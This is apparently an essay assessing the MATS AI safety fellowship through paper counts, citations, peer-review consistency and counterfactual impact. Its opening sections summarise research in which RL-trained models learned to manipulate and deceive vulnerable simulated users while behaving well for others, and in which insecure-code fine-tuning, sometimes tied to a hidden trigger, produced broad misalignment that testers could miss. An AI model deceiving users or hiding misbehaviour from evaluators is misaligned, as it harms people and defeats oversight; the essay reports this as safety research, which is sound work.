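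Human judgement is therefore probably part of the cause, though the paper describes it as only part. The finding also fits the results on consultants, since a system optimized for approval can get it without being right.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the fellows Marcus Williams and Constantin Weisser and four co-authors trained models with reinforcement learning on thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly with everyone else, so a developer checking a random sample of conversations could easily miss the manipulation.

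Adding safety training or having another model filter out bad examples helped in some settings but backfired in others, leading to subtler manipulation. The users were simulated, so the experiments can't show how common such behaviour would be with real people. According to MATS, NeurIPS workshops accepted the paper.

### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned models on the narrow task of writing code with security holes without telling the user. When given prompts unrelated to code, the models then claimed that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, but the fine-tuned models still gave good answers some of the time.

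Insecure code alone was not enough to cause this. When the researchers changed the training data so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the broad misalignment did not appear. The models may have been learning something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give people bad code, although Betley and colleagues say they have no full explanation. In another experiment, they paired the insecure code with a trigger in the prompt. These models were misaligned only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know about it would probably have missed the misalignment.

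Several of the same researchers found that models trained on insecure code could describe what they had learned. One model produced the sentence "The code I write is insecure" without having been trained to describe itself.

By September 2026, MATS fellows were trying to predict such failures before training. *Alignment Forecasting* poses over 5,000 questions about whether training a given model on a given dataset will make it worse in a specific way, such as more deceptive. Leading models did poorly when asked directly. A system that combined a model's assessment of the dataset with past failure rates did well above chance, but *Alignment Forecasting* describes it as not yet reliable enough to guide the choice of training data.

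### How much of this did fellows write?

MATS lists all these papers in its catalogue, but the proportion of authors who were MATS fellows varies a lot. The citation counts below come from MATS's pages for summer 2023, winter 2023 and summer 2024. They appear to date from August 2026, except for the manipulation paper's, which appears to date from March.

| Paper | Fellows named by MATS | Authors | Citations | Fellows' equal share |
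|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | 1 | 5 | 1,062 | 212 |
| Sycophancy | 1 | 19 | 757 | 40 |
| Steering Llama 2 | 4 | 6 | 671 | 447 |
| Original activation steering | 3 | 7 | 475 | 204 |
| Debate | 2 | 10 | 244 | 49 |
| Manipulation | 2 | 6 | 44 | 15 |
| Emergent misalignment | 1 | 8 | not given | – |

The last column divides each paper's citations equally among its authors. On that basis, fellows account for about 970 of the 3,253 citations, or 30%. Equal division is crude, because a first author usually does much more of the work than one in the middle of a long author list. It undervalues the contributions of Panickssery and Williams, who were first authors, and probably that of Meg Tong, who was second of 19 on the sycophancy paper.

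Author lists also change between versions of a paper. An early version of the activation steering paper had six authors, three of them fellows. *Activation Addition*, a page on co-author Gavin Leech's website, describes a later version with a new title, experiments mainly on a Llama 3 model and a seventh author. The added author reduced the fellows' share from a half to three-sevenths, although none of the fellows had done less work.

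MATS is also inconsistent about whom it labels a fellow. It names only Daniel Tan on the emergent misalignment paper, but its summer 2024 page credits another of that paper's authors, Xuchan Bao, as a fellow (under the name Jenny Bao) for the paper on models describing their own behaviour. MATS names Shashwat Goel as a fellow on a 2023 paper about representation engineering, but not on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge that Goel also co-authored and that appears on the same page, where only one of the benchmark's 57 authors is named as a fellow. MATS may be deliberately leaving out people who did the work outside the program, but its pages give no such rule. The emergent misalignment paper could therefore just as well have two fellows among its eight authors as one.

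## Do paper counts measure a contribution to AI safety?

Paper counts are decent evidence that MATS fellows can do research that independent reviewers accept, but much weaker evidence that this research makes AI safer. Nobody can directly observe a fall in the risk of an AI catastrophe, at least not in time to decide next year's grants. Funders and applicants therefore have to judge MATS by indirect measures, and papers are the easiest to check.

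### What papers are good for

MATS does not choose the peer reviewers who judge its fellows' papers. It does choose the mentors, who choose the fellows, and many readers of a LessWrong post already share its assumptions. ICML had 17,886 reviewers in 2026 (Kim, Deng and colleagues, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, 2026), and probably few of them had a stake in how MATS fellows did.

Papers may also bring safety questions to researchers who would never read a safety forum. By the independent count, safety papers grew from 0.3% of accepted papers at the three conferences in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers whose text the researchers could retrieve had such a link, so most of the growth came from papers without one. Earlier papers may have helped cause this growth,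 but ChatGPT also contributed by making many people take AI more seriously at about the same time.

Publishing most clearly benefits the fellows. Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, said in a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that employers want newcomers to have a strong piece of work with their name on it, enough technical skill, and references from people the employer trusts. He added that having MATS on a résumé is often not enough for fellows who leave without a good piece of work. The interview was a friendly one, since MATS sponsors the podcast and the host has donated to MATS, but Kidd's comment about résumés went against his interest in promoting the fellowship as a credential.

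Kidd would also accept a preprint that people are talking about instead of a conference paper, which supports counting good work but not main-track acceptances in particular.

### Would the papers exist anyway?

In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. MATS describes this as 78% of respondents, but that would be 56 of the 72, and only about 49 had published anything. The figure is more likely 78% of those 49, or about 38 people.

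The number of papers MATS was responsible for depends on what the 38 alumni meant by "possibly" and "probably", two answers that MATS combined. If all 38 chose "possibly" and meant a one-in-three chance that the paper would never have appeared, MATS was responsible for about 13 of the 49 publications. If they all chose "probably" and meant four in five, it was responsible for about 30. The survey is therefore compatible with anything from a quarter to three-fifths of the publications, even if every alumnus judged their own case perfectly. Fewer than half of the alumni replied, and those who did may have judged too generously, because people tend to think well of a program that paid them and introduced them to their friends.

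Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, audited 17 such programs, including MATS, and found that none had published a comparison of participants with similar people who did not take part. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist from outside AI safety, called MATS one of the most transparent of the 17. The audit also points out that 30% of alumni surveyed said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that motivated might well have entered the field without help, in which case MATS would be crediting the program with results that came from its skill at choosing people.

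I think that worry is fair about careers but less convincing about particular papers. People don't get weekly meetings with a senior researcher just by being willing to work unpaid. In the survey, 72% of alumni called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value. Without the program, many alumni might still have entered the field but written different or worse papers.

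Kidd replied in the comments that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into safety work faster, rather than to recruit people who would otherwise never have done it. The survey gives this some support, since 10% said MATS brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. A paper that appears six months early raises the total only for those six months. Whether those months matter depends on how soon one expects dangerous AI, and they matter a lot if, as Kidd expects, artificial general intelligence arrives within a few years.

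For a better answer, Thomas-Walters proposes that MATS compare applicants it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected, since their scores are nearly the same, and check who was working full time on AI safety 18 months later. The study would include publication as a secondary outcome because anyone can look it up without relying on survey responses. One commenter objected that a few exceptional fellows may account for most of a program's value, and that studying borderline cases would miss them. Thomas-Walters replied that exceptional applicants are also the most likely to succeed even without the program.

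The comparison would need many borderline applicants, probably from several programs, but MATS would not have to turn away anyone it wanted. Kidd says the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times. The grantmaker has not published the results.

### How much of acceptance is luck?

NeurIPS has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues ran a larger experiment in 2021 (*The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*). They randomly split the reviewers of 882 papers into two groups that didn't know about each other, and had the authors answer each set of reviews separately. The committees disagreed about 203 papers, or 23.0%.

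That sounds tolerable until one considers how few papers get in. If both committees had accepted papers at random at the actual rate of 22.7%, they would have disagreed about

$$2 \times 0.227 \times (1 - 0.227) \approx 35\%$$

of them. Real reviewing was therefore only about a third better than a lottery by this measure. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about half. The committees were even worse at agreeing on the best work: they picked 29 and 25 papers for talks or other special attention, and only three were the same. Many of the disagreements were over borderline papers, and in 48% of the answers to a follow-up survey, the senior reviewers involved said the paper could have gone either way.

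This is bad news for anyone judging a fellow by one acceptance or one rejection. It matters less for a total, because some papers get lucky while others don't. If paper $i$ has a probability $p_i$ of acceptance, and the decisions are independent, the variance of the total is

$$\sum_i p_i(1 - p_i)$$

which is also the number of papers one would expect a first committee to accept and a second to reject. For the 48 main-track papers that the independent researchers credited to MATS, half is 24, and the square root of 24 is about 5. So with different reviewers, MATS might easily have had 43 or 53 papers, but hardly 20. That is more than enough luck to change the order of MATS, Mila and Google DeepMind at the top of the count.

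Authors can also resubmit rejected papers. A paper with a 40% chance of acceptance at each conference has a 78% chance of getting into at least one of three, so the paper count partly measures how persistently authors resubmit.

The experiments are old, and the conferences have grown since then. ICML submissions rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used public scores from 36,113 ICLR papers to simulate a second committee's decisions for each year from 2017 to 2025. The estimated disagreement was 20 to 25%, with no clear trend. The method somewhat overestimated reviewers' consistency when Huang tested it against the 2021 experiment, so the true disagreement may be higher.

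Some reviewers also now use language models for their reviews. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), an analysis of reviews submitted to ICLR labelled 21% as entirely AI-generated. AI detectors can mistake a human review polished by a model for one the model wrote. But in a survey after ICML 2026, Kim and colleagues found that 22.5% of reviewers who had agreed to use no language model admitted to using one.

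I would not assume this makes the decisions worse. Kim and colleagues also randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to a strict or a more permissive rule, and the acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%, respectively. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid human experts and found the AI reviews better by every measure they could construct. They studied article reviews in general, though, and a hurried conference reviewer who pastes a paper into a chatbot may get a less impressive review.

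Accepted papers can also contain mistakes. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker that went through 2,500 published papers, most of them from ICLR and NeurIPS. It reports that 23.8% of the ICLR papers and 30.8% of the NeurIPS papers contain at least one potentially substantive mistake. Of 316 problems that the checker flagged, 263 were real.

### Topics that conferences rarely publish

The independent researchers assigned each of their 2,328 safety papers to one of 17 topics. Interpretability, alignment training, adversarial robustness and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) make up 73% of the papers. Nine papers are on AI control, which means getting useful work out of a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Five are on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to show a flaw so that they can study it. Two are on AI welfare.

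MATS fellows work on a different mix of topics from the one in the conference papers. The next table compares the papers with the rough shares Kidd gave for MATS's program in January 2026. The categories don't match exactly, so I combined some of the smaller ones.

| Area | Safety papers, 2019–2026 | Share of safety papers | Share of MATS program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% | 26% |
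| Oversight, monitoring and control | 226 | 10% | 18% |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | 55 | 2% | 27% |
| Agency, multi-agent safety and AI welfare | 74 | 3% | 12% |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 1% | 10% |

The gap for evaluations comes partly from how papers are labeled, since including red-teaming papers would raise the share from 2% to 15%. The gap for governance is harder to attribute to labels. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that MATS's policy track aims less at preprints and more at turning technical research into something policymakers can use. That work doesn't add to the conference total, even when a governance fellow does it well.

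The conferences may not be responsible for the small number of papers on control. The independent researchers counted only accepted papers, so they cannot tell whether reviewers rejected work on control or hardly anyone submitted it. Control is also a young field, and Kidd thinks that research on it could not have happened before models became capable enough, while the count goes back to 2019. The count also assigns each paper only one topic, so a paper about monitoring an untrusted model may be listed under monitoring when it would fit equally well under control.

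The people who compiled the count do not treat it as a measure of contribution to AI safety. They recommend working on the quality, relevance and long-term impact of safety research instead of only raising the number of papers. They wanted to rate each paper's relevance to existential risk, but they found language models poor at it, and human judges can contradict each other.

### Organisations and careers

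Marius Hobbhahn, who took part in MATS in the winter of 2022–23, says that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". If Hobbhahn is right, helping to bring Apollo about could be worth more than many papers, but primary attribution credits the papers that Apollo's staff lead to Apollo. Jesse Hoogland, another alumnus, says that the research agenda of Timaeus, an organisation that studies how models develop during training, would probably have emerged without MATS, but more than a year later.

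MATS says on its homepage that 75% of its alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. In January, Kidd said that 80% had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety, counting independent researchers living on grants. The difference could come from different definitions, or from the many fellows who had finished since then and were still looking for work.

Some of those jobs are not meant to produce many papers. People who manage and support researchers, whom Kidd calls "amplifiers", can make their colleagues more productive without ever being a first author. Kidd expects them to become the most sought-after kind of employee within a year or two as AI takes over more of the coding.

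But a job is harder to credit to MATS than a paper is. As Thomas-Walters points out, a placement makes the field bigger only if both the fellow would not have entered the field otherwise and the employer would not have found someone equally good. None of the 17 programs has published anything on the second condition. A paper at least lists its authors, and outsiders can read it and judge whether it was worth writing.

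The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, has tried to avoid this problem by measuring quality-adjusted research years. The unit is based on 2,000 hours of work by a research scientist, with adjustments for other kinds of researcher. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* applies it to an undergraduate course, a university group, research stipends and a fellowship for students. The paper covers only the benefits to technical research, so even this broader measure leaves out governance.

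A calculation that one reader made in the same unit shows how it works. Assume that a program spends \$30,000 for each new safety researcher, who then does ten quality-adjusted years of research. That is

$$\frac{10}{\$30{,}000} \times \$1{,}000{,}000 \approx 333 \text{ research years per million dollars.}$$

If half of those people would have become safety researchers anyway, the answer drops to 167. If they also stay for three years instead of ten, it drops to 50. I like that people have to write down their assumptions to make this estimate, which they don't have to do when counting papers. But the estimate is only as accurate as their guesses, whereas anyone can check whether a paper exists.

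### Publishable or important?

Judging MATS by paper counts could also change what the program does, which would be worse than measuring it badly. Conference deadlines already influenced what fellows worked on in the spring 2024 extension, and a program that wanted more papers could go further by choosing mentors whose projects produce results on schedule.

Some LessWrong users complain that MATS now selects for coding and machine learning experience over an understanding of why AI might be dangerous, and that few mentors still work on the basic principles of agency. Others reply that the field needs people who can run experiments, because senior researchers have more good ideas than they can carry out, and that mentors, rather than MATS, choose the fellows.

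The mix of topics is some evidence that MATS doesn't choose its research to get papers accepted. Interpretability is the largest safety topic at the conferences, so a program chasing acceptances should have kept doing as much of it as possible. According to one former participant, a third to a half of projects in the early 2024 program were on mechanistic interpretability. By January 2026, interpretability of all kinds had fallen to 26%. MATS chooses its mentors mainly on the advice of 20 to 40 senior researchers and heads of organisations, who may also follow fashions, but apparently different ones from conference reviewers.

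A published safety paper can also help make AI more powerful. Kidd says that "all safety work is capabilities work". The standard example is training on human feedback, which researchers developed partly to make models do what people want. It also made chatbots useful enough to sell, which brought in money to build stronger ones. Kidd is undecided whether the tradeoff was worthwhile, but suspects that someone else would soon have done the same.

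A paper count gives research that also improves products the same weight as research that only makes models safer. Counting citations could make the problem worse, since a method that improves products will attract readers who have no interest in safety. Kidd argues that companies will adopt safety methods only if the resulting models can still compete, so research that makes models safer while keeping them competitive is worth having even if it also improves the product. That seems right for some methods, but identifying them requires looking at each paper.

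MATS has also been accused of training people for capabilities research. It replied that its typical fellow was already a graduate student in machine learning or another technical subject, and that most would have ended up working in AI anyway. In the 2024 survey, only one of the 72 respondents was working on capabilities, although MATS later heard from two more. If MATS is right, many fellows would have written machine learning papers without the program, and MATS changed what those papers were about. That change could be very valuable, but a count of papers would not measure it.

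A defender of AI Safety Camp, another training program, would use publications more modestly, as a sanity check. The defender thinks the camp should not aim for prestigious conferences, but that a fall in papers, grants and jobs from one edition to the next would be a reason to worry.

MATS opened its August 2026 call for Residency applicants with its fellows' 215+ papers and 17,000+ citations. In the same call, MATS tells applicants that it values the quality and seriousness of their work above titles, credentials or "formal publications", and that many of its strongest candidates have done their best work in confidence or never published it. The different standards make some sense, because the Residency takes at most 30 people a year, few enough for MATS to read their work, while hardly any donor or applicant will read 215 papers. In the much larger main program, reviewers do score applicants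 on their publication records. Residents don't need conference papers, but MATS expects each of them to leave with "a substantial body of reviewable work".
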